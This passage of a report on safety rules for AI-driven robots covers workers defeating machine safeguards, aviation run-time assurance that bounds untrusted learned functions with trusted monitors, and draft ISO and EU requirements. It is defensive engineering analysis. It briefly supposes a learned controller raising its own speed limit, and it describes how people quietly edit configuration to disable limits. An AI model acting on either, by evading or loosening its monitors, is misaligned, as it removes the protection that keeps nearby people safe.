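The later German survey, from 2020 to 2022, asked about machines instead, and a Swiss survey by the accident insurer Suva asked about companies. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah describe the Swiss result in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020).

| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apfeld and colleagues, 2006 | 940 people, metalworking | Protective devices | 37% |
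| DGUV, 2020–2022 | 839 people, many industries | Machines | 27% |
| Suva, Switzerland | 300 companies | Companies | 50% |

These figures cannot show a trend because the 37% covers devices in metalworking, while the 27% covers machines in many industries. In wood and metal companies, the later figure was 40% of machines. Most respondents to the later survey (57%) believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years. DGUV recruited them partly through safety seminars, trade fairs and social media, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The Swiss figure sounds worse than the others but may reflect a lower rate. If each company had 20 machines and people defeated safeguards on 3.4% of them at random, half the companies would have at least one affected machine.

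A safety function rated PL d may fail dangerously up to 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If the machine runs for 2,000 hours a year, the chance of such a failure within 20 years is at most about 4%. The respondents in 2006 estimated that 14% of protective devices were permanently defeated at any one time. If they were even roughly right, a worker was more likely to be unprotected because someone had defeated the device than because it had broken.

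Defeating safeguards also injures people. A quarter of the respondents to the later survey knew of an accident it had caused in a company where they worked or advised, and EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. That total is hard to verify because the insurers' statistics do not record defeating separately.

### Why people do it

Of the machines in the 202 cases, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery was not the main cause. About half carried a CE mark, by which a maker declares that a machine meets EU law. Defeating the device took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases required no special tool or key.

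Faster work, pressure to perform and higher output made up 43% of the reasons respondents gave in 2006 for why people defeat safeguards. Operators in the documented cases also wanted to watch the machine as it worked, which a closed guard often prevented. Of the machines whose safeguards people had defeated for automatic operation or set-up, 30% to 40% had no safe way to do the job with the safeguard on. In more than two thirds of cases where people defeated a device for a special task, they left it defeated during automatic operation.

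Operators underestimated the danger, rating it 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors rated the same machines 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that long experience without an accident makes a machine with defeated safeguards seem harmless. Companies also tolerated defeated safeguards in nearly 60% of cases, and in 19 cases the maker's technicians had shown operators how to defeat them.

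The later survey found a similar pattern. Respondents most often linked defeating safeguards to clearing faults (63%), set-up (52%) and repair (51%), and half knew of a case where a superior was aware of it. In companies that tolerated the practice, it affected an estimated 33% of machines, compared with 23% in other companies. Managers' tolerance may have caused part of that difference, but companies with badly designed machines may also be more inclined to tolerate defeating.

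People get close to a moving machine when they set it up, clear faults or repair it, and many of the robot deaths in US records happened during maintenance or troubleshooting. Safeguards are therefore often missing when people most need them.

### Reducing the incentive

Older rules focused on making safeguards hard to defeat. EN 1088, the European standard that preceded ISO 14119, required interlocks that people could not bypass with objects such as a screw, coin or key. Stronger switches stop casual tampering, but SICK warned in its chapter that they can move the tampering into the control cabinet, where a worker walking past cannot see that the protection is off.

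KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), by Ralf Apfeld, gives priority to designs that leave people little reason to defeat a safeguard, followed by physical obstacles and then automatic checks that detect a defeated device. The legal basis is the Machinery Directive's requirement that designers allow for foreseeable misuse. If a safeguard gets in the way of necessary work, a designer can foresee that somebody will remove it.

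An annex to the 2013 edition of ISO 14119 gives designers an assessment matrix for finding such problems. In the matrix, developed by DGUV's research institute, the designer records what a worker would gain by working without the protective device. If people could clear a jam much faster with the door open, for instance, the designer might add a mode that lets the machine move slowly with the door open while someone holds an enabling switch. DGUV now offers a web application for this kind of assessment, according to *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*.

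One machine maker that contributed to the 2006 report had tried this approach by offering an optional mode for observing the process during production. It reported that customers hardly ever defeated safeguards on machines with this mode. The evidence is only the company's own observation. The company acknowledged that operators could misuse the mode, but still judged it safer than a defeated door switch.

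Haghighi and colleagues turned the idea into a tool for machines already in use. It lists 72 possible incentives, covering ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, behaviour and the company's attitude to safety. Five safety practitioners applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines in Quebec. They gave the highest rating, "High", to clearing a jammed conveyor and to teaching a robot in its cell, where opening the enclosure triggered an emergency stop. The incentives they marked for the robot task included the time the safeguard took and how easily someone could disable it.

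Universal Robots and Hyundai Robotics allow movement at up to 250 millimetres per second during teaching. A shared limit like this gives technicians a permitted way to work close to a moving robot, so they have less reason to defeat the door interlock. Limits for learned controllers could do the same for tasks such as watching a new model try a job for the first time.

### Nuisance stops on robots

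Unlike a door, a speed limit inside a motor drive does not block anyone's view or reach. In the later German survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said the same of light barriers, pressure mats and similar devices. DGUV explains that workers generally find these devices less of a hindrance. A motion limit should be unobtrusive too, if it rarely stops the robot for no reason.

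The list of incentives for defeating safeguards that Haghighi and colleagues used includes false alarms and unnecessary trips, and their review names unreliable safeguards among the most common reasons for defeating them. However, that incentive was not marked for any of the 37 activities in Quebec, perhaps because most of those machines had doors, fences and fixed guards. The German surveys did not measure how often safeguards stopped machines unnecessarily. The case against unnecessary stops therefore rests mainly on the broader finding that people remove what slows them down, and there is no measured rate of such stops at which people begin to defeat safeguards.

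If a robot had 20 nuisance stops a day, as in the earlier example of handing over parts, and each restart took two minutes, the company would lose 40 minutes a day. Someone who spent 12 minutes defeating the check, the average in the German cases, would recover that time after six stops. Changing a limit in a configuration file could take less than a minute and would be much harder to notice than a taped-down switch. Apfeld and colleagues warn that their cases may under-represent software tampering.

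A shared test of a motion limit should therefore report nuisance stops as well as violations. In the earlier test plan, the joint's drive trips at 1.85 rad/s, so a laboratory could count a nuisance stop whenever the drive tripped but the external encoder showed that the joint had stayed below that speed. Nuisance stops are harder to judge when the limit depends on people. If a robot stops because somebody passes two metres away, one laboratory may call the stop unnecessary and another may call it sensible, so the test has to specify how close a person must be to justify a stop.

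The test also has to be long enough to show that nuisance stops are rare. A robot that passed the earlier plan's 1,000-move test could still average 1.5 nuisance stops in a day of 500 moves. If each restart took two minutes, defeating the limit would save as much time in four days as it took to do. To show with 95% confidence that there is no more than one nuisance stop in 20 working days, the laboratory would need about 30,000 moves without one. At ten seconds each, these would take about 83 hours, or three and a half days with the robot running unattended.

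Nuisance stops and violations have to be measured with the same settings, because reducing one can increase the other. Suppose the joint is moving steadily at 1.8 rad/s, and random errors in the drive's speed readings have a standard deviation of 0.02 rad/s. About 0.6% of readings will be above the trip speed of 1.85 rad/s. At 1,000 readings a second, the drive would stop the joint almost immediately.

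The maker could require three high readings in a row before the drive trips. If the errors are independent, noise alone would then cause a stop about once in 70 minutes at that speed. But the drive would react two milliseconds later, and a joint accelerating at 10 rad/s² would gain another 0.02 rad/s in that time. To stay within the declared limit of 2.0 rad/s, the maker would have to lower the trip speed to 1.83 rad/s, and the working speed to 1.78 rad/s to keep the same gap. The joint would run about 1% slower, but operators would no longer have most of their reason to defeat the limit. A maker who could change the settings between tests might avoid that compromise by making the drive sensitive for the violation test and tolerant for the nuisance test.

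The rate also depends on how close the learned controller takes the joint to its limit. Buyers could compare drives using a standard set of moves, but they would also need a trial with the actual model and task. After each model update, the operator could compare the number of stops in the robot's log with the number in that trial. If stops rose suddenly, the operator would have reason to adjust the model or the task before someone turned off the limit. A sudden fall to zero could mean that someone had already turned it off, so the operator would have reason to check.

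## What does aviation show about bounding software that cannot be fully verified?

The machinery standards were developed around equipment whose makers could describe its behaviour in advance. Since the 1990s, aviation engineers have been working on how to use a function that nobody can fully verify in a machine that can kill people. Learned controllers now pose the same problem for robots. The aviation engineers' main answer is run-time assurance, which uses a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback to bound an untrusted function while it operates.

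### How aviation normally comes to trust software

Aircraft makers must develop a function more rigorously when its failure would have worse consequences. A safety assessment grades each function's possible failures from "no effect" to "catastrophic", and the grade determines the required level of rigor, from E to A. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, sets 26 objectives for level D software, whose failure would have minor consequences, and 71 for level A software. ARP4754B sets out the corresponding process for whole aircraft and their systems.

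Engineers write down what the program must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against the requirements. They also measure how much of the code the tests run. If one branch runs only below 500 feet and no test went that low, the measurement shows that the branch was not tested. Aviation relies on this documented process because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, nobody can fly enough failure-free hours to confirm the lowest failure rates.

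Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why a neural network does not fit the certification process. Its behaviour comes from training examples instead of written requirements, and nobody can trace one of its numerical weights back to a requirement. The coverage measurement is also useless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can score 100%. A picture of an empty corridor would count as full coverage even if no test ever showed the network a child there.

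Regulators have therefore begun with learned functions whose failure matters little. Collins Aerospace trained a small neural network to suggest the best cruising altitude, which otherwise takes much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is only level D. Collins and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed on what evidence would be acceptable, including the training data, the test results and the conditions in which the network may operate. EASA, the European regulator, will not at first accept learned components at level A or B. A learned controller that can drive a robot arm into somebody's chest is closer to the functions EASA excludes than to an altitude adviser.

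### The five parts of run-time assurance

ASTM published F3269, a standard practice for bounding such functions, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues who worked on the revision, traces the idea to a 1998 proposal in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable one. The 2021 version of the standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is written for drones but says parts of it may suit crewed aircraft.

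The function that needs bounding is the "complex function". It may be a neural network, or a bought-in component whose maker has no development records to show. Four trusted parts surround it:

- The input manager checks data before the other trusted parts use it. It rejects values that are out of range or "not a number", the special value that can slip past a simple speed check, and compares measurements with one another.
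- The safety monitor continuously compares the machine's behaviour, or the complex function's output, with a threshold.
- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time, which the monitor selects.
- The recovery function supplies commands that keep the machine in a safe state and, where possible, bring it back to a condition in which the complex function can resume.

ASTM distinguishes the threshold that triggers a recovery from the bound that the machine must never cross. In the earlier test plan for one joint, the drive trips at 1.85 rad/s and the joint must stay below 2.0 rad/s. The joint has behaved as designed if it reaches 1.9 rad/s and then slows down, but the protection has failed if it reaches 2.01 rad/s. The gap between the threshold and the bound must cover every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and ASTM requires the designer to quantify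 those delays. It also advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the complex function and the recovery function.

Each part has a counterpart on a robot, though the last two columns of this table differ greatly in difficulty.

| Part | Robot arm | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The learned controller and its planning software | The learned controller, which may also keep the robot upright |
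| Input manager | Compares two angle sensors on each joint | Also combines tilt, foot contact and joint angles into an estimate of balance |
| Safety monitor | Compares each joint's speed and angle with its limits | Also predicts whether the robot can still catch itself |
| Switch | Blocks the model's commands and starts the stop | Hands all the leg joints to another controller at once, perhaps in mid-stride |
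| Recovery function | Brakes, then cuts the power | Steps, stands still or crouches without falling |

Makers can already buy a safety-rated drive that does most of what the middle column lists for a single joint. The right-hand column requires balancing software that is itself trusted, which the Siemens team working with the Unitree humanoid did not have.

### The same assurance level, and no gaps

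Two of the requirements would change how makers build robots, and one concerns the level of assurance. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer first works out the level that the complex function would have needed, then applies that same level to the parts that bound it. If a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, the designer avoids having to verify a neural network, but the monitor, switch and recovery function all have to reach level A.

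The requirement would disqualify many research filters as protection on a robot. Suppose an arm could crush a hand, and that hazard calls for PL d. A filter that uses a depth camera to steer the arm around people could count as protection only if the camera, the recognition software and the computer together reached PL d. The maker could still use the filter to reduce stops, but would need a simpler, better-proven safeguard beneath it.

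One aim of the 2021 edition is to let designers upgrade the complex function after approval with as little recertification as possible. Robot makers would benefit from this even more than aircraft makers, because they may update a model every few weeks.

The other requirement is about coverage. ASTM defines it with sets:

coverage = (conditions that a monitor covers) ∩ (conditions that a recovery function covers)

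The symbol ∩ means that the machine may operate only where both apply. Suppose an arm's monitor measures speed correctly with any load, but the maker has shown only that the brakes stop the arm in time with loads of up to 3 kilograms. With 5 kilograms, the monitor would detect excessive speed but the brakes might act too late, so the arm is not allowed to lift that much. If the limit depends on seeing people and the camera fails in dim light, the arm is not allowed to work in dim light, however good its brakes are. The designer can close a gap by adding a monitor or a recovery function. Otherwise the machine has to stay out of those conditions.

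The coverage requirement is hard for humanoids to meet. A recovery that works on a dry, level floor does not justify letting the robot climb stairs. The network in a robot like Figure's Helix 02 also keeps it balanced, so to meet the requirement the maker would have to add a separate, trusted balance controller or keep the robot where a fall cannot hurt anybody.

The second course has a precedent in ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones that fly over unpopulated land, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe. If a drone crosses a virtual boundary, a monitor ends the flight so that the drone does not reach a populated area. Bringing it down is acceptable because nobody is underneath. The same argument could justify shutting down a humanoid robot in a fenced cell, but not in a kitchen, where it could fall on someone.

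ASTM also lets a person serve as the recovery function. In one of its examples, from an FAA software specialist, the pilot backs up a learning autopilot and can disengage it or take the controls. A person with a remote control can't do this for a humanoid, because the operator might need a second to react, and in that time a standing robot's uncorrected lean would grow about 30-fold.

F3269 contains no numerical limits and no test harness. Designers set their own bounds and false-alarm rates, write them into the aircraft's specification and verify them by ordinary engineering methods. Two makers could therefore both follow F3269 and still produce evidence that is hard to compare.

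### An automatic rescue for fighter pilots

The best field evidence for this kind of protection comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. ASTM's first worked example is ground collision avoidance. The complex function in that example is the pilot, who is licensed but can still become disoriented or pass out.

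The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 G and returns control to the pilot. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor radioed him to recover. The aircraft recovered automatically. A louder or earlier warning would not have helped because the student was unconscious.

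The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version, explains why the system's purpose comes last. The system switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up based on a false reading could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. And if it kept interrupting normal flying, pilots would turn it off, and it could no longer prevent collisions.

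Robot makers should adopt the ranking with care. A trained pilot is usually still flying when Auto GCAS switches itself off, but when a limit beneath a learned controller switches itself off, that controller runs the robot without the limit meant to bound it. A fixed arm should therefore stop when its safety sensors disagree.

To keep interruptions rare, the Air Force measured what pilots consider an interruption. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. An automatic recovery is a nuisance if it starts before the pilot's comfort limit, and too late if it starts after the last moment at which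 a full-strength pull-up would clear the ground. The interval between these two points is the "nuisance budget".

The designers expressed the budget in seconds, whereas earlier systems had used height above the ground. Time works better because the height a jet loses while recovering varies greatly with its speed. A jet in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres during a 5-G pull-up, but at half that speed it loses only about 110 metres. A trigger at a fixed height would therefore be far too early in one dive or fatally late in the other. Lyons and colleagues report that the acceptable timing was the same for all aircraft, as long as the recovery used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability. The case for common contact limits on robots is similar, because the human part of the calculation can be shared even though the mechanical part differs from machine to machine.

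A laboratory could run a similar experiment with a robot arm. Volunteers would watch the arm approach a dummy hand and press a button when they wanted it to stop. Suppose they typically press when the arm is 30 centimetres away and moving at one metre per second. If the arm brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10 centimetres to stop. That leaves 20 centimetres, or 0.2 seconds, in which an automatic stop would be neither a nuisance nor too late. A sensor delay of 0.1 seconds would use up half of that time. There has been no agreed definition of a nuisance stop on machines, and this experiment would define it as a stop that comes before volunteers typically press the button.

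Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, which helped the pilots anticipate it. But a pilot who sees this cue could also be tempted to fly lower and harder, believing the system will always intervene. People working beside a robot could similarly come to rely on its limits and reach past a moving arm because it has always stopped before.

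According to Shapiro, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure before the system entered service. By the rule of three, this implies a failure rate of at most about 0.2% per recovery under similar conditions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 F-16s and 12 pilots, perhaps because it is older. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force had expected to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

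Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves for the F-22 fighter, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. But a video of an aircraft levelling itself while its pilot is unconscious is hard to interpret as anything but a save. The US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers have had a system that only warns the pilot, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Navy will now fit the automatic system, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

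Fighters have so much thrust that a single manoeuvre, the wings-level climb, works nearly everywhere. The FAA VAIL Project notes that slower aircraft need at least three, a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side, and the monitor has to choose among them. Similarly, braking is nearly always right for a bolted-down robot arm, but a humanoid needs several options because standing still, stepping and crouching each suit different situations.

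### The 737 MAX

An automatic function that overrides a person can also cause fatal accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

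In October 2018 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

The software did what its specification required, so tracing every line of code to a requirement would not have helped. The fault was in the requirement itself. The safety assessment was also wrong. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. A rule that ties the rigour of the protection to the assessed hazard depends on that assessment being right. If a robot maker assumes that people will always step back in time, it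 may set the required level of rigour too low, and the protection will then be inadequate even if every bounding part meets that level.

The consistency checks that ASTM F3269 requires of an input manager address this weakness, although the standard did not apply to the 737 MAX and MCAS was not a run-time monitor. In the corrected aircraft, MCAS compares readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

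The lesson for robots is that an arm's lowest layer of protection should only be able to stop the arm, not steer it. A filter that steers the arm, such as a control barrier function, may move it into the person it was meant to avoid if a sensor is faulty. When a faulty sensor triggers a joint's speed limit instead, a fixed arm stops unnecessarily, which is annoying but seldom dangerous.

A walking robot cannot follow that advice, because its recovery function has to move the legs. It also needs better sensing than an arm does. If two tilt sensors disagree, the robot can detect a fault but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. An arm can respond by stopping, but a humanoid has to decide which way to step, so it needs a third sensor or an independent estimate from its legs. Otherwise a single bad reading could make a balanced robot throw itself sideways.

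### A test suite that competitors share

Aviation also has shared test suites, and one of the best developed covers software interfaces. It tests conformance to the Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE), a standard for military avionics that lets one supplier's program run on another supplier's computer. A supplier can download the test suite and run it on its own software. An independent verification authority then checks the results, and The Open Group, the standards consortium that runs the certification scheme, issues the certificate and lists the product in a public registry.

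A certificate means that the software uses the permitted interfaces in the permitted way. Airworthiness authorities still decide whether it is safe to fly. Gariepy's draft harness for actuator limits could use the same arrangement. Makers would find most faults privately with a free test suite, and buyers would rely on the outside check.

Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners comes closer to having a shared test of behaviour. When two airliners converge, their units must coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, even if different companies made the units. RTCA, a US standards body, therefore publishes minimum performance standards with tests, and a maker has to show the FAA that its unit meets them. Makers had little choice about sharing these tests, because a unit that followed private rules could steer an aircraft into the one it was meant to avoid. Robots from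 different makers rarely depend on one another so directly, so one of the strongest reasons for a common test rarely applies to them.

### The unfinished standard for learned functions

Bounding a learned function does not settle how to develop it well. In 2019 two aviation standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee to write a standard for this, ARP6983 or ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gave June 2026 as the publication target. The standard missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

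The first edition will cover only models that learned from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. A developer may not use the standard if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. A VLA that imitates human demonstrations would meet the learning requirement. Many walking controllers would not, because they learn by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027.

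Bezzecchi and colleagues also describe the regulators' reservations about the standard. EASA worries that it will arrive too late for its own rules. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises how a model was developed over how the finished model performs. It wants measured properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Robot makers face the same choice between evidence about development and evidence about performance. An outside laboratory can repeat a test of a finished robot, but it has to rely on records to check how the robot was developed.

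*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is working on requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA's guidance so far covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. Robots that act without anyone approving each movement have more in common with EASA's third category, advanced automation, which it left for later.

ASTM finished two editions of F3269 within four years of each other, while the machine-learning standard is still a draft after seven years. The most likely explanation is that F3269 applies familiar engineering to the parts around the learned function and requires almost nothing of the function itself. A robotics committee that wanted a result soon would do well to start with the parts around the learned function too.

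### What robotics lacks

Aviation's rules work partly because of the institutions around them. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, and neither can sell a new design until an authority has approved it. The authority can also withdraw that approval from a whole fleet. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Robotics has many more makers, some only a few years old, and the makers of most industrial robots declare their own machines compliant.

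Approving software in advance does not guarantee that it is safe. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor. Investigations after the crashes revealed more. International rules require the country where an airliner crashes to investigate, and flight recorders store what the sensors measured and what the controls did. Investigators could see from the recordings that MCAS had acted on false readings in both crashes. The Ohio records of robot injuries, by contrast, are too brief to show whether a limit failed, was set too high or had been switched off.

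Missing data can also delay a protection that works. According to Shapiro, Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of its accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis lacked the flying hours needed to turn accident counts into rates. Once he had collected them, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, and the programme resumed. The Ohio injury data has the same gap, with no reliable count of employees, let alone of robot operating hours.

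Auto GCAS keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, which stays where the map shows it, but no map shows where people will be. The system's record therefore supports limits on a robot's joint speed, torque and position better than limits on its distance from a person.

Even without a licensing authority, a factory could already write the requirements for matching assurance levels and full coverage into a purchase contract, and an insurer could make them a condition of its policy. Aviation's accident investigators would be harder to replace. A robot could keep a record of the last few minutes of its joint speeds, active limits and command sources, much as a flight recorder does, but someone independent of the maker would need the right to read it after an injury.

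## Who is writing the rules for AI-driven robots, and would makers adopt common tests?

Standards committees, the EU and the Chinese government are each writing part of the rules for AI-driven robots, and much of the work is unfinished. Robotics has no licensing authority like the FAA. The table gives the latest known status of the main texts as of December 2026.

| Text | What it covers | Latest known status |
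|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Second working draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | In final approval in September 2026 |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Industrial robots in the United States | Published in October 2025 |
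| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Six Chinese national standards | Humanoids | Approved in 2026, in effect from 1 April 2027 |

### ISO's three drafts

ISO 25785-1 is the text most likely to apply to a humanoid in a factory. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. This category suits a safety standard better than "humanoid" would, because a robot with a human-looking torso on a broad wheeled base doesn't topple when its power fails.

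The standard is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover the humanoid that kicked a boy at an amusement park. It also excludes robots when a person alone controls their speed and direction, so the same machine could be covered under a learned controller but not when someone steers it remotely. A second part, on complete installations, will follow.

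Development of the ISO standard for humanoids began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to mid-2028, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier with a place on the working group. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* expected publication in 2026 or 2027, but mid-2028 is more plausible because a committee draft still has to go through an ISO-wide vote and final approval. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages by April 2028, so some could be working among people before the standard exists.

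ISO 25874 could hold shared limits and tests because it is a type-B standard, the kind that applies across many machines. However, it excludes the two established families, industrial robots covered by ISO 10218 and service robots covered by ISO 13482. A test of command limits in ISO 25874 would not apply to an ordinary factory arm unless ISO 10218 also referred to it. The draft does cover service robots used around people of any age or ability, including children, for whom nobody has measured the pressure at which contact becomes painful.

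The new edition of ISO 13482 is the closest of the three to publication. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide based on a September check of five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published. It adds that the applicable standard depends on how a robot is used, so the same humanoid may fall under different rules on a production line and as a service robot. A buyer therefore needs to decide how the robot will be used before asking which tests it has passed.

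### Tests for robots that balance

A committee cannot set a pass mark for balance until someone defines how to measure it. Researchers have not focused on this problem. Most of the 121 studies Sárosi reviewed dealt with physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

The fullest plan comes from an IEEE study group of more than 60 members, who worked for over a year (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). The resulting paper, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), identified no published test method specifically for humanoids. It also found a problem with the PL and SIL reliability scales, which count dangerous failures per hour, because a humanoid can fall over when nothing has failed.

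Suppose people or loads upset a humanoid's balance ten times in an eight-hour day, and it recovers 99.9% of the time. It will fall about once in 100 working days, or 1.25 × 10⁻³ times an hour, even if every sensor and motor works perfectly. PL d permits at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. To match that, the robot could fall only once in 1.25 million disturbances, and a laboratory would need about 3.75 million pushes without a fall to show this with 95% confidence. At one push a minute, the test would take about seven years. Most falls would hit nobody, so the target for falls can be less strict, but somebody still has to choose it. Prather and Keller suggest borrowing from the car industry, where ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works.

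The report lists six possible tests: standing still while pushed, walking over varied ground, carrying loads, handling objects, falling and recovering, and physical contact with a person. A laboratory would record results such as the largest push the robot withstood and how long it took to recover. According to the report, the possible combinations of task, floor and disturbance far outnumber the tests anyone could write, and nobody has proved that good results carry over to real work.

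The report also shows how much space a cautious approach would need. One example is a clear zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, in case it topples. The humanoids in its survey averaged 163 centimetres tall, which gives a zone of 8.3 square metres. If the robot needs a second to put both feet down and stand still, somebody walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second gets 1.6 metres closer in that time. Adding that distance to the radius expands the zone to about 33 square metres, which would take up much of a busy warehouse aisle.

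Like Prather's slides on humanoid standards, the report leaves measurement to ASTM and IEEE and safety thresholds to ISO. ASTM already has a subcommittee on legged robots. More than 20 of ASTM's test methods for emergency-response robots don't depend on how the robot moves, and laboratories regularly use them on four-legged robots. In June 2026 ASTM launched a committee on AI in manufacturing, F50, which ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore describe as a venue for new test methods. Test methods could be ready before the ISO standard, because experts can agree on how to push a robot without agreeing on how hard a push it must withstand.

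### What EU law will require

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, calls its treatment of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" a central feature. The safety requirements are in Annex III, where section 1.2.1 covers control systems. If a machine's behaviour or logic is fully or partly self-evolving and the machine is designed to work with some autonomy, three conditions apply:

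- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and these data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The first condition is close to the rule that no command outside the declared envelope reaches the motor. The condition contains no numbers, so each maker defines the movement space for its own machine. A position limit can enforce that space but not the task. An arm that is supposed to pack boxes could pick up a knife from the same table without leaving its movement space. The condition does not mention speed or force, although the general duty to prevent hazardous situations covers both.

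Another part of section 1.2.1 applies to every control system, whether or not it learns. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A learned controller that could raise its own speed limit would break this requirement. The machine must also log each version of the safety software uploaded after its sale and keep that record for five years after the upload.

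How much data the one-year rule covers depends on what counts as a decision. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the industry association CEMA, tells makers to expect to store data each time safety software makes a decision. A drive that checks a joint's speed 1,000 times a second makes 7.2 billion comparisons in a 2,000-hour year. If each comparison counts as a decision and takes 16 bytes to record, one joint would produce about 115 gigabytes a year. If only interventions count, a few megabytes might be enough. The records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provision does not give injured workers, insurers or independent laboratories a right to see them.

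It is also uncertain which robots the three conditions cover. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* notes that the Regulation gives no technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. A narrow reading covers only models that keep learning in use, which would exclude most VLAs because most deployed models have fixed parameters. Intertek, which sells testing and certification, favours a reading based on what the system can do, which could include a model that stopped learning before sale. A cautious maker would assume the wider reading, since defining and enforcing a movement space is good practice anyway.

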